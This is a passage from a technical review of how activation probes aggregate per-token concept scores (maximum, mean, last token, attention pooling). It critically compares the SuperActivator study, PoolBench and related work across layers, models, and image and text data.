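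Taking the maximum token score suits labels that mean the concept appears somewhere in the text. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) calls this the standard multi-instance assumption, under which a bag of items is positive if at least one item in it is positive. The paper also warns that training a classifier through a maximum can be unstable, because a single item gets all the credit for a right answer.

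Some models add an extra token, called [CLS], to the input to summarize it. This token needs its own concept vector $v_{\text{cls}}$, because its activations differ from those of ordinary tokens. The random token serves as a control. If it does as well as the last token, the last token has no special value as a summary.

Attention-weighted aggregation learns a second vector $q$, the query, which sets each token's weight. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trains the query together with the classifier, repeats this with three random seeds and averages the scores. If $q$ is zero, all tokens have equal weight and the result is the mean score. If $q$ points in the same direction as $v$ and is very long, nearly all the weight goes to the highest-scoring token, so the result is close to the maximum score.

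### Dilution and stray tokens

When only a few tokens mention a concept, the maximum score can detect it better than the mean. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, and the three that mention a dog each score 4. The scores of all other tokens are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected mean for the text is 12/200, or 0.06. For texts of the same length that don't mention a dog, the mean has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so many of them will have a higher mean. The maximum for the text with the dog is at least 4, while the maximum for a text without one is typically about 2.7.

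A threshold of 3.5 on the maximum token score detects every dog text and falsely flags about 4.5% of the other texts. A threshold of 0.12 on the mean score falsely flags the same share but detects only 20% of the dog texts.

In a review of a hot-dog stand, also 200 tokens long, the word "dog" might score 5 while no other token scores high. The maximum is then 5, so the detector wrongly reports a dog. That token adds only 0.025 to the mean, which will usually stay below 0.12.

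One compromise is to average the scores in a sliding window and take the highest average. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* calls this rule "max of rolling means". With a ten-token window, a window containing the three adjacent dog tokens averages about 1.2, and one containing the stray token averages about 0.5. The highest window average in an ordinary text would be around 0.8, so a threshold of 1 would usually classify both texts correctly. The rule would miss the dog if the three tokens were far apart.

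### The SuperActivator study

Goldberg and colleagues make the fullest case for using the maximum token score, in a December 2025 paper that they later revised. They call tokens with extremely high concept scores SuperActivators. Their detector marks a concept as present if the input contains at least one SuperActivator, which is the same as comparing the maximum score with a threshold.

The six main datasets cover fairly different concepts. Three contain images. COCO has 5,000 photographs labeled for everyday objects, Pascal has 4,503 images labeled for objects and their parts, and OpenSurfaces has 3,578 labeled for materials such as wood and glass. The other three contain text. One has 8,868 school essays from PERSUADE, with counterclaims and rebuttals marked. Another has 2,232 reviews of Apple's El Capitan operating system, labeled for topics such as speed or installation. The last has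 5,427 Reddit comments from GoEmotions, extended with neutral sentences. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct processed both images and texts. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, processed only images, and Qwen3-Embedding-4B processed only texts.

The study used four kinds of concept vector in its main comparison: the mean of the positives, linear separators (linear probes without a constant term), k-means centroids, and separators trained to recognise the k-means clusters. For the two cluster-based kinds, the researchers kept the candidate with the best validation F1 for the concept.

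The group chose the layer and threshold separately for each combination of concept and aggregation rule, using F1 on validation data. They tried six to nine layers per model. This is fairer than using one layer throughout, because different rules may work best at different layers. The table gives test F1 for Llama with linear separators, averaged over concepts with more weight on frequent ones.

| Dataset | Random token | Last token | Mean | [CLS] | Prompting | Maximum |
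|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Pascal | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| PERSUADE | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Taking the maximum token score beat the other methods by 5 F1 points on OpenSurfaces and 14 on COCO. Across models and vector types, it had the best average in 47 of 48 configurations. The exception was Qwen on the essays with cluster separators, where prompting scored 0.493 and the maximum scored 0.479.

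The last token's poor results are less informative than they look, because the group didn't fit concept vectors specifically to last tokens. Every rule in the table except [CLS] uses the same vectors, which the group fitted to tokens from anywhere in the input. In an image, the last token is also a patch at the edge, so there is no particular reason to expect it to summarise the rest.

Fitting the vector to the rule does seem to help. Neither text model has a [CLS] token, so for texts that column uses the average of all token activations and a vector fitted to such averages. The mean column averages token scores instead. With the same vector, the two would be identical:

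$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (z_i \cdot v) = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i\Big)\cdot v$$

The columns therefore differ mainly in how the group fitted the vectors. Fitting them to averages raised F1 from 0.51 to 0.55 on the essays, from 0.52 to 0.58 on the reviews and from 0.28 to 0.35 on the comments. The maximum still scored 9 to 12 points higher, so its advantage on these texts isn't due to badly fitted vectors for the mean.

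### How few tokens carry the signal

The maximum rule can work well whether many or few of a concept's tokens score high. To find out how many do, Goldberg and colleagues kept the rule and varied the threshold. They collected the scores of all validation tokens that belong to a concept, such as every patch labelled "dog", and set the threshold so that only a fraction $\delta$ of these scores exceeded it. For most concepts, F1 peaked when $\delta$ was between 5% and 10%. At lower thresholds, more of the concept's tokens passed, but so did more unrelated ones.

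The sweep rules out a clean separation between the two groups of tokens, since a low threshold would do no harm if they were cleanly separated. The peak at a small $\delta$ is weaker evidence for an unusual tail of extreme scores, because any detector that takes the maximum over many tokens needs a high threshold. Each unrelated token is another chance for a false alarm.

In an invented example, half of the texts contain a concept in 30 of their 200 tokens. The scores of the concept's tokens are normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of all other tokens are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation. If each text is scored by its maximum token score, F1 peaks at a threshold of about 3.3. Only about 10% of the concept's tokens exceed that threshold, although neither distribution has a heavy tail, and the mean would classify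 these texts better than the maximum. The stronger evidence that the signal is concentrated in a few tokens is therefore that the maximum beat the mean on real data.

The group also tried a fixed $\delta$ of 10% for all concepts. With Llama's linear separators, this beat the best competing method on seven of eight datasets, counting two additional ones. F1 fell slightly on COCO, from 0.827 to 0.803, and sharply on the essays, from 0.639 to 0.516, below the 0.551 for averaged activations. The fixed rule avoids tuning a threshold for each concept, but it requires labels for individual tokens, whereas the tuned threshold requires only a label for each image or text.

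Most inputs containing a concept had at most about one SuperActivator for every five of the concept's tokens. After adjusting for input length, the researchers found no tendency for SuperActivators to appear at the beginning or end.

Sparse autoencoders were an exception. With their features as concept detectors, the mean and the maximum were nearly tied on most datasets, at 0.579 and 0.578 on COCO and at 0.631 each on the reviews. F1 also hardly changed with $\delta$. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty explains this, because it removes weak responses and shrinks strong ones. Removing weak responses would also have helped the mean in the dilution example. If the 197 tokens that don't mention a dog had scored exactly zero, a mean of 0.06 would have been enough to identify the text, because no noise would have hidden it.

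The two additional datasets are partly synthetic. On CLEVR, which consists of computer-generated pictures of single coloured shapes, the maximum was best in six of eight configurations and tied in a seventh. Several rules had close to a perfect score. On iSarcasm, the maximum was best in only one of eight configurations. The sarcastic texts in iSarcasm are real tweets surrounded by literal sentences from GPT-4o, and the negatives are sincere rewrites that GPT-4o expanded.

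The group suspects that the generated text left artefacts but doesn't identify a cause. Llama's linear separators reached an F1 of 0.71 on a random token, when always answering yes would give 0.50. So almost any token seems to reveal something about the label, perhaps because the style differs throughout the text. Rules that use the whole text would then do well, and averaged activations did score best with Qwen, at 0.917 against 0.885 for the maximum.

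### Why a few scores might pull away

Goldberg and colleagues offer a theory of how these extreme scores arise. It concerns attention heads, the parts of a layer through which each token takes in information from other tokens. Call a head concept-aligned if tokens with high concept scores attend mostly to each other and if what they take in raises their concept scores further. In the simplest case, such a head changes token $i$'s score from $s_i$ to

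$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\gamma s_i s_j}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma s_i s_k}}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the addition, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the scores influence the weights. Suppose both are 1, which exaggerates the effect, and we apply the head three times to 20 tokens. One token starts with a score of 2, one with 1, and the other 18 with 0.

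| Token | Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 2.00 | 3.46 | 6.91 | 13.82 |
| Second | 1.00 | 1.62 | 4.75 | 11.66 |
| Each of the other 18 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 5.97 |

In the first step, the highest-scoring token attends mostly to itself and its score rises a lot, while the tokens at zero spread their attention evenly and their scores rise little. The gap between the top two tokens grows from 1 to 1.84, and the gap between the second token and those that started at zero grows from 1 to 1.47. In later steps, all tokens attend mainly to the highest one, so their scores rise by similar amounts. The top token's score is 2.1 times the second's after one step but only 1.2 times after three, and the other tokens' scores are also rising relative to the top score.

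The paper proves both parts of this pattern for the simplified head. Every gap grows by a factor of $1 + \lambda\gamma\bar{V}$, where $\bar{V}$ is an average variance of the scores under the attention weights. If a few scores lie far above the rest, so that this weighted distribution is skewed upward, the gaps at the top grow fastest. Eventually the weights concentrate on the most extreme tokens, and the relative differences between scores on the same side of zero shrink. The paper claims that real models have too few layers to reach that stage.

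When the rest of the network adds noise, only gaps that are large compared with that noise grow reliably. The theory also starts from an already skewed distribution and, as the group acknowledges, doesn't explain where the skew comes from.

The group found at least one head of this kind for every concept in every real model it tested, with a median of six. To test whether these heads matter, the group switched them off one at a time, from the most to the least aligned, at one depth per model. It measured how much this narrowed the gap between the top 5% of scores and those in the middle, then compared the result with 64 random removal orders. In 80 of 83 concept-model pairs from COCO and GoEmotions, the gap narrowed more when the most aligned heads were removed first. The three exceptions were "appliance", "electronic" and "TV" in CLIP.

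This is decent evidence that the heads help create the gap. The result is partly expected, though, because the group had selected heads that write along the concept direction, and random heads are a weak comparison. The group measured scores only right after the affected layer, so the result doesn't show how much detection at later layers depends on these heads.

### Pooling activations before classifying

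*PoolBench* (Agarwal) compares 19 aggregation strategies on 17 concepts and three language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B). The concepts include academic tone, toxicity, planning and causation, and most passages have 300 to 500 tokens. Each strategy combines a passage's activations into a single vector, which a linear classifier then scores. The table shows some of the results, averaged over concepts and models.

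| Strategy | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean of four segment means | 0.780 |
| Mean weighted by the attention each token receives | 0.770 |
| Mean | 0.770 |
| Random token | 0.765 |
| Last token | 0.764 |
| Mean of the last four tokens | 0.760 |
| Maximum of each number in the activations | 0.748 |
| First token | 0.502 |

The first token scores at chance because it is the same start marker in every passage. Surprisingly, the last token scores no better than a randomly chosen one. In long passages with a consistent style, any token far enough from the beginning may carry enough information for the probe to identify the style.

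The winning strategy splits a passage into four segments, averages each one and then averages the four results. By its formula, this is almost the same as the plain mean. The two are identical for a passage of 400 tokens, and for any length from 300 to 500, tokens in the last segment count at most about 4% more than the others. Such a small difference in weights makes the strategy's lead of 0.010 over the plain mean hard to explain. Some of the lead may come from toxicity and deference, which have much shorter texts whose segments can be quite uneven. The code may also differ from the formulas, since the strategies called "first token" and "[CLS]" have the same formula but score 0.502 and 0.663. It seems safest to treat the winning strategy as a version of the mean.

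Results also differ widely between concepts, which the averages don't show. All but a few weak strategies do very well on easy concepts such as academic tone. The choice of strategy matters most on six concepts of medium difficulty, including toxicity, deference and frustration, where the winning strategy beat the last-token strategy by 0.042 to 0.113 in each model.

Five concepts have an average AUROC well below 0.5, such as 0.39 for causation. Agarwal describes these scores as near chance and concludes that the models represent the concepts poorly. But with about 700 passages of each kind, chance would rarely move AUROC more than 0.03 away from 0.5. The low scores may instead come from how the data was made. For all five concepts, each negative is a positive passage with the words that signal the concept removed or replaced. If cross-validation put the two versions in different folds, the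 classifier would have trained on a near copy of a test passage with the opposite label, and would tend to get the test passage wrong. If so, the scores for these concepts are weak evidence about either the models or the strategies.

Agarwal also argues that the extraction technique matters more than the aggregation strategy, because the best and worst of four techniques differed by 0.15, while the best strategy beat the common default of using the last token by only 0.016. The second gap leaves out the worst strategy, which trails the best by 0.28. Without the weakest extraction technique, the other three differ by at most 0.03, so the evidence for a general ranking is thin.

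### Why the two benchmarks seem to disagree

Averaging over tokens does well in *PoolBench* and taking a maximum does poorly, whereas the maximum does best in almost every case in the SuperActivator study. But the two studies compute the maximum differently. The SuperActivator study computes a concept score for each token and takes the highest. *PoolBench* takes the highest value of each activation dimension separately, which can combine values from different tokens.

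Suppose the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8) and a text has two tokens, with activations (3, −2) and (−2, 3). Their scores are 0.2 and 1.2, so the maximum score is 1.2. Taking the maximum of each number separately across the tokens gives (3, 3), an activation that neither token has, with a score of 4.2. If one of the vector's weights were negative, choosing the highest value of the corresponding number would lower the score. *PoolBench* tested taking the maximum of each number but not the maximum of concept scores, so the rank of the first strategy is no evidence against the second.

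The benchmarks also use different kinds of concepts. Some occupy only part of the input, such as a chair in a photograph or a rebuttal in an essay, while others, such as an academic tone or a bureaucratic style, are present throughout a passage. *PoolBench* also fits a new vector for every strategy, including the last token, which helps explain why the last token trails the plain mean by only 0.006 there.

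Combining each activation across tokens can still work on short texts. Hazenoot and colleagues compared three strategies on their sentences from company reports and news. Taking each activation's maximum across tokens worked best for social and governance content, while using the last token's activations worked best for environmental content. They suggest that environmental content is simple enough for the last token's activations to capture, while the other two topics depend on a few strong signals.

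In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) used three language models to detect true answers to questions and positive reviews. The last token's concept score separated the labels better than the maximum score across tokens in all six combinations of model and concept. However, they had fitted their concept vectors to last tokens, not for taking the maximum. The last-token baseline in the SuperActivator study had the reverse problem. The choice of concepts probably matters too, since an answer's truth depends on the whole sentence and there may be no single word that indicates it.

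Sadeghi and Becker cite AxBench as a study that uses the maximum, as do Goldberg and colleagues, but the AxBench paper also describes using the mean. The difference could affect how its scores compare with those of other studies, because AxBench's hard negatives contain stray words that can make the maximum misleadingly high.

Averaging may also be more dependable for a property of a whole answer. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested probes that estimate how uncertain a model's answers are. On familiar data, using the last token of the answer worked about as well as averaging over all its tokens, but averaging worked better on new data. A random token was about as robust to the change of data as the last token, and *PoolBench* also found the two about equally good.

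### Long inputs

Taking the maximum score produces more false alarms on longer texts, because every extra token is another chance for a high score. In the dog example, a threshold of 3.5 on the maximum gave false alarms on 4.5% of texts with 200 tokens. The rate would be 37% with 2,000 tokens and 99% with 20,000. Real token scores are not independent, so the true rates would differ, but a threshold tuned on short texts is unlikely to suit long ones.

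The mean has the opposite problem, because three relevant tokens count for less as the text gets longer. Attention weights reduce this dilution but don't remove it. Suppose $z_i \cdot q$ is 4 for the three dog tokens and 0 for all others. The three tokens then receive 45% of the total weight in a text of 200 tokens, but 0.8% in a text of 20,000.

The attention probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini raised too many false alarms on long inputs, and the group was also concerned that a short harmful passage would have too little effect on the score. One of their alternatives, MultiMax, has several heads, each with its own learned weights, and uses only the highest-scoring token for each head. The group applied this rule when running the probe but didn't always use it in training. Another alternative computes attention-weighted averages in sliding windows of ten tokens and takes the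 highest. A harmful passage then shares weight only with nearby tokens, however long the input is. But the highest window score also tends to rise with input length, so the threshold still has to be set using inputs about as long as those the probe will be used on.

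## Do results hold across layers, models and modalities?

Methods usually rank in roughly the same order across layers and models, but their scores often change, and a layer that works well for one concept or model can work badly for another. There is less evidence on modalities. In the SuperActivator study, taking the maximum token score worked best for both images and text, but the main text results cover only 25 concepts, compared with 138 for images.

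### Why separability changes with depth

Before the first layer, a token's activation contains little more than the token itself, which is enough to detect a dog from the word "beagle". But in "Our beagle slept all day because it was old", the activation for "it" can indicate a dog only after attention heads have brought in information from "beagle". Sarcasm, or a rebuttal in an essay, depends on even more context, so detectors for these concepts should do poorly in the first few layers. Near the output, a language model's activations increasingly serve to predict the next token, and information that doesn't help with this can become harder for a probe to detect.

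A simple measure of separability at a layer is the distance between the average scores of the two groups, in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{(\mu_P-\mu_N)\cdot v}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu_P$ and $\mu_N$ are the average activations with and without the concept, $v$ is the concept vector, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores within each group. A layer can raise $d$ by moving the averages apart and lower it by adding unrelated variation along $v$. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, $d = 1$ gives an AUROC of 0.76 and $d = 2$ gives 0.92.

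### Depth curves

Goldberg and colleagues tested how well patches of OpenSurfaces materials, such as wood and glass, separate from unrelated patches across layers. They measured the share of a material's patches that score higher than 98% of unrelated patches, which would be 2% if the two groups overlapped completely. This share rose steadily with depth and levelled off in the middle layers, at about 40% on average.

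They conclude that most patches showing a concept remain largely indistinguishable from unrelated ones, but the 40% share is not enough to establish that. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with equal spread, this share would correspond to $d = 1.8$ and an AUROC of about 0.90 for single patches. The real scores have a long upper tail, so the true AUROC may be lower. Still, a cut-off as strict as the 98th percentile makes the overlap look worse than a ranking measure such as AUROC would.

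In images, F1 followed a similar pattern, rising with depth, levelling off around the middle layers and falling slightly at the final layer. The pattern was less regular in text, where F1 peaked early for some datasets and concepts but generally improved again toward the middle and later layers. With Llama's linear separators, the best layer for an image concept was most often 78% to 90% of the way through the model, while the best layers for text concepts were more spread out.

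The late peaks are compatible with the plateau, because tiny differences decide which layer ranks first when the curve is nearly flat. Counting how often each layer wins can therefore make the choice of layer look more important than it is. Detecting simple visual properties may not require deep layers. An earlier version of the paper reported good detection from both early and late layers on CLEVR, where the concepts are colours and shapes.

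The best threshold also changes with layer depth. In early layers, F1 was usually highest when a very small share of a concept's token scores exceeded the threshold. In later layers, the best share was usually 10% to 30% for images and about 10% for text.

One recent study found almost no change with depth. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, ignore the size of the numbers in an activation and look only at whether each is positive or negative. They chose 50 tokens by hand for each of 175 concepts, in areas such as animals, emotions and professions, and ran every token in the vocabulary through the model on its own. If a given number is positive for a share $p^+$ of the concept's tokens and a share $p^-$ of the others, its score is

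$$\frac{1+|p^+-p^-|}{2}$$

which is 0.5 for a useless number and 1 for a perfect one. The average score stayed between 0.848 and 0.915 across all layers of four language models, and varied by less than 0.056 with depth. At least 98% of the concepts were detectable at every layer.

The curves are probably flat because the task is mostly about recognising words. The models were given each token without context, so later layers have little to add. Even the embedding matrix, the table of token vectors used before the first layer, separated the concepts' tokens from the rest of the vocabulary with an average AUROC of at least 0.995. In running text, where context matters, the average AUROC for features found from isolated tokens ranged from 0.82 to 0.96 across the four models. The study therefore doesn't conflict with the rising curves of Goldberg and colleagues, since a detector can recognise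 "beagle" at any layer but can't work out what "it" refers to at every layer.

### Four ways to choose a layer

Fixing the layer in advance prevents researchers from picking one that scores well by chance, but it can favour one method over another. In the AxBench results for Gemma-2-9B, difference in means had a higher AUROC than the linear probe at layer 20 and a lower one at layer 31, by about 0.02 each time.

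Another option is to choose the best layer for each concept on validation data, as Goldberg and colleagues did separately for each aggregation rule. This requires enough labelled validation examples for every concept, and the result reflects the tuning procedure rather than the performance of a single layer. Comparisons between models also depend a little on how many layers are tried. On images, Goldberg and colleagues tried nine layers of Llama but only six of CLIP, which gave Llama more chances to include a good one.

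For each model, *PoolBench* compares all pooling strategies at the layer where plain mean pooling has the highest average AUROC over all 17 concepts. Agarwal wanted a rule that avoided favoring the winning strategy. This rule is sensible but not completely neutral, because strategies that closely resemble the plain mean, including the winning average of segment averages, are likely to do best at the same layer, while the last token might do better at another.

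The strictest rule is to choose a layer on one model and apply it to another without further tuning. Results from Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, suggest that this would work for some concepts only. They trained probes at every layer of two small models and noted where the average score of positive examples rose most steeply:

| Concept | Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) | Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers) |
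|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Layer 22 (85% of depth) | Layer 14 (88%) |
| Truthfulness | Layer 14 (54%) | Layer 1 (6%) |

For toxicity, the layers with the steepest rise in Gemma and Llama have different numbers but nearly the same relative depth. For truthfulness, converting Gemma's layer to the same relative depth gives layer 9 of Llama, which is far from Llama's steepest rise. The comparison is rough because the layer with the steepest rise may not be the most accurate, and because Llama's truthfulness scores were close to zero.

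### Choosing the layer on test data

Suppose a dog detector has the following F1 scores at four depths:

| Depth | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation F1 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Test F1 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

A researcher who chooses a layer using the validation data picks the one at 75% depth and reports a test F1 of 0.73. One who chooses by test score picks the layer at 50% depth and reports 0.78. That layer may be slightly better, or its higher score may be due to chance in these test texts, and the second researcher has no unused data left to check.

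Reporting only the best layer's test accuracy tends to overstate how accurate the detector is. Suppose its true accuracy is 0.80 at each of nine layers, and the test set has 100 texts. Each measured accuracy then has a standard deviation of 0.04. If the errors at different layers were independent, the highest of the nine accuracies would average about 0.86. In practice, layers share many errors. If the correlation between their measured accuracies were 0.75, the highest would average 0.83.

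Averaging over many concepts does not remove this inflation if each concept has its own layer, because every score is too high by a similar amount. Choosing one layer for all concepts together greatly reduces it, from 0.06 to about 0.01 with 25 concepts and independent errors. In *PoolBench*, Agarwal seems to choose and score layers on the same training passages, but this should do little harm because the choice is among only three layers per model and uses an average over 17 concepts.

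### Do methods keep their order at other layers?

Agarwal compared the scores at each pair of candidate layers within a model and found rank correlations of 0.961 to 0.990. The paper therefore calls the ranking of strategies independent of the layer.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear because they cover all 323 combinations of a concept and a strategy, and scores differ far more between concepts than between strategies. If each concept's 19 scores fell in a range that overlapped with no other concept's, and a change of layer completely reversed the order of the strategies within every concept, the rank correlation would still be 0.993. This is an extreme case, since the ranges of real concepts do overlap, but a correlation near 0.98 mainly shows that the same concepts remain hard to detect.

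A second statistic in the paper, the intraclass correlation, measures how closely the scores from the three layers agree, with 1 for perfect agreement. When calculated for a single concept, it does compare strategies. It averaged 0.88 for Llama, 0.86 for Gemma and 0.92 for Mistral. These averages are reassuring, although a few very weak strategies, such as the first token, make high agreement easier to reach. For contrast and causation, the values were only 0.34 on Llama and 0.40 to 0.57 on Gemma. Both are among the concepts whose negatives are edited copies of the positives, so their scores were already doubtful.

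A strategy that fails badly at one layer will therefore probably fail at others too. The plain mean's 0.006 lead over the last token is much less certain to hold, since the reversal in AxBench shows that methods with similar scores can swap ranks.

The best layer also depends on the extraction technique. Agarwal found that logistic regression did best at an earlier layer than difference in means on Mistral, and that the weakest of the four techniques did best at an earlier layer in every model. A layer chosen for one technique can put another at a disadvantage, so the paper compares each technique at its own best layer.

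### Where a concept is readable and where it forms

Each layer of these models adds to an activation instead of replacing it, so information from an early layer can remain readable in all later layers. The layer with the best detection score may therefore come long after the layers that computed most of that information.

To find how earlier layers contributed to a probe's score, Palit and colleagues approximated parts of the model with sparse features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, and traced which features contributed. These features varied between prompts and layers, but a common core appeared early and persisted through the network. So the relevant information had begun to build up well before layer 22, where toxicity scores in Gemma rose most steeply.

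Activations often grow longer with depth, which can also make the score rise steeply. If a layer doubled every activation, the gap between the average scores would double, but so would the standard deviation, leaving $d$ and AUROC unchanged. A curve of raw scores can therefore rise at a layer where the concept becomes no easier to detect.

Related concepts can become readable at quite different depths. Nalagatla and colleagues gave a model the words "the capital of France is" and compared the signs of the last activation with those of every token in the vocabulary. By 12% of the model's depth, the closest tokens included "capital", "city" and "currency". By 38%, they included "London", "Madrid" and "Paris", but "Paris" didn't dominate until about 75%. A detector for cities would therefore have worked at a much earlier layer than one for Paris.

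In another experiment, they corrupted a question's subject token and then restored only its original signs at one early layer. Across eight models, this recovered a median of 94% to 100% of the lost probability of the right answer. They conclude that the content of the answer is present in the earliest layers. A simpler explanation is that restoring the signs gives the model back the word "France", from which the later layers can work out the answer as usual. The experiment shows that the signs carry most of the information about the subject, but not that "Paris" is already present in that layer.

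### Comparing models

A fair comparison between models has to match several things besides the test data, including the relative depth of the layers. *PoolBench* used layer 31 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B (97% depth), layer 28 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B (67%) and layer 16 of 32 in Mistral-7B (50%). The candidates for Mistral went no deeper than layer 24, so none matched the relative depth of the layer used in Llama.

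The scale of the scores also differs between models. At the layers in the table above, Palit and colleagues measured an average toxicity score of 102.5 in Gemma and 0.43 in Llama. This difference doesn't show which model detects toxicity better, because multiplying all scores and the threshold by the same positive constant changes neither the AUROC nor the best F1. Goldberg and colleagues reduced such differences by normalising the activations of each layer and subtracting their average, using statistics from the training data.

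Tokenisers can affect comparisons between models because they split the same text differently. Agarwal set passage lengths using Llama's tokeniser, so the same passages had different token counts in the other two models. In the study by Nalagatla and colleagues, Mistral's smaller vocabulary had single tokens for only 171 of the 175 concepts, so its average leaves out four concepts, which could make the set slightly easier or harder.

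Training can matter more than architecture. Nalagatla and colleagues tested two image models with the same architecture, DINOv2-Base and ViT-Base, on 12 broad categories of ImageNet photographs. DINOv2-Base, which was trained on images without labels, detected 9 categories with an average AUROC of 0.831. ViT-Base, which was trained on ImageNet's own labels, detected 11 with an average of 0.977. ViT-Base's lead is unsurprising because its training labels came from the same dataset as the test photographs, but the gap is larger than most of the differences between methods in this literature.

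When these things are not matched, small differences between methods are hard to interpret. The table shows AUROC in *PoolBench* for four strategies, averaged over the 17 concepts.

| Strategy | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of four segment means | 0.780 | 0.784 | 0.776 |
| Mean | 0.767 | 0.775 | 0.768 |
| Last token | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.751 |
| Random token | 0.766 | 0.772 | 0.757 |

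The last token scores 0.010 higher than the plain mean on Llama, but 0.011 lower on Gemma and 0.017 lower on Mistral. Agarwal gives an uncertainty of about 0.010 for an average over all concepts, so part of these differences may be noise. Depth may also explain them, since the last token can gather information from the passage over nearly all of Llama's layers but only half of Mistral's. With one layer per model, we can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of depth.

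Larger differences are more stable. The four extraction techniques ranked in the same order in all three models, with difference in means first and logistic regression second, although the two were only 0.001 apart on Gemma.

The extraction technique can affect which model looks better. Goldberg and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct and Qwen3-Embedding-4B on the software reviews from El Capitan, using the maximum token score. With linear separators, both models reached an F1 of 0.696. With the mean of the positives as the concept vector, Llama reached 0.525 and Qwen 0.674. Someone who tried only the second technique might have concluded that Llama represents these topics poorly, even though linear separators detect them equally well in both models.

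### Images and texts

The SuperActivator study applies the same methods to images and texts, so it allows a closer comparison between them than most studies do. The table shows test F1 with linear separators. The "Summary" column gives results for the [CLS] token in images and for averaged activations in texts.

| Dataset | Concepts | Model | Summary | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 29 | CLIP | 0.702 | 0.791 |
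| | | Llama | 0.566 | 0.827 |
| OpenSurfaces | 26 | CLIP | 0.499 | 0.557 |
| | | Llama | 0.455 | 0.567 |
| Pascal | 83 | CLIP | 0.746 | 0.824 |
| | | Llama | 0.644 | 0.823 |
| PERSUADE | 2 | Llama | 0.551 | 0.639 |
| | | Qwen | 0.523 | 0.586 |
| El Capitan | 9 | Llama | 0.580 | 0.696 |
| | | Qwen | 0.620 | 0.696 |
| GoEmotions | 14 | Llama | 0.348 | 0.449 |
| | | Qwen | 0.343 | 0.466 |

The maximum scores highest in every row, which is good evidence that its advantage isn't limited to one model or to images. The size of the advantage varies a lot, and on images this is mostly because of the [CLS] token. CLIP and Llama are within 0.04 of each other when the detector uses the maximum, but CLIP's [CLS] token does better than Llama's by 0.04 to 0.14. CLIP's training compares this token's output with captions, so we would expect the token to summarise the objects in a picture. On COCO, the maximum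 leads [CLS] by 9 F1 points in CLIP and 26 in Llama, and Llama's larger lead is due as much to its weak [CLS] token as to the strength of the maximum.

For texts, averaged activations stand in for a [CLS] token. Unlike a [CLS] token, the average was not trained to summarise the text, and it gives a comma as much weight as the word that carries the emotion. The maximum scores 6 to 12 F1 points higher than the average. Comparing these gaps with those for images therefore can't show whether summary tokens work better in one modality.

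The Llama results in this table probably come from two different stacks of layers, so comparing modalities within Llama would also mean comparing two networks. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct processes images in a separate encoder before its language layers use them. The image results include a [CLS] token, which the language layers lack, so the image activations most likely come from that encoder.

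Token labels also differ between images and texts. For images, people drew outlines around objects or materials, so a patch labelled "dog" usually shows some part of a dog. Text labels cover whole passages. GoEmotions labels every word of the original comment with the emotion, including words such as "I" and "the", and El Capitan labels whole sentences. When only a few tokens in an emotional comment score high, the detector may be missing the emotion in the other words, or those words may contain none. This uncertainty affects measurements of single tokens and any vector trained on them. It is usually clearer whether a text contains the concept at all.

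Inputs also differ in length between modalities. An earlier version of the paper equates 0.75% of an image's patches with about 12 patches, which implies about 1,600 patches per image. A short Reddit comment has far fewer tokens, even with neutral sentences around it. Because the maximum score tends to rise with the number of tokens, a threshold from one modality would not work in the other even if the scores had the same scale.

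### Unequal sets of concepts

The datasets in the table have very different numbers of concepts. Pascal alone has 83, including "airplane" and "eyebrow", which is more than three times as many as the three text datasets together. The essays in PERSUADE have labels for seven elements of an argument, but Goldberg and colleagues used only two, counterclaims and rebuttals. The result for essays is therefore an average over two concepts, and either one can change it a great deal.

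The paper's uncertainty intervals do not cover this problem. For Llama on the essays, the score is 0.639 ± 0.026, and the group calculated that interval by resampling the test essays. It describes how the score might vary with other essays and the same two concepts. It doesn't show how well the method would find other concepts, such as the main claim or the evidence in an essay.

Testing more concepts doesn't always provide proportionally more evidence. COCO's 29 concepts include "vehicle" as well as "bus", "car", "train" and "truck", so several of them depend on the same photographs. The averages also give more weight to frequent concepts, so a method could do badly on many rare objects and still have a good average.

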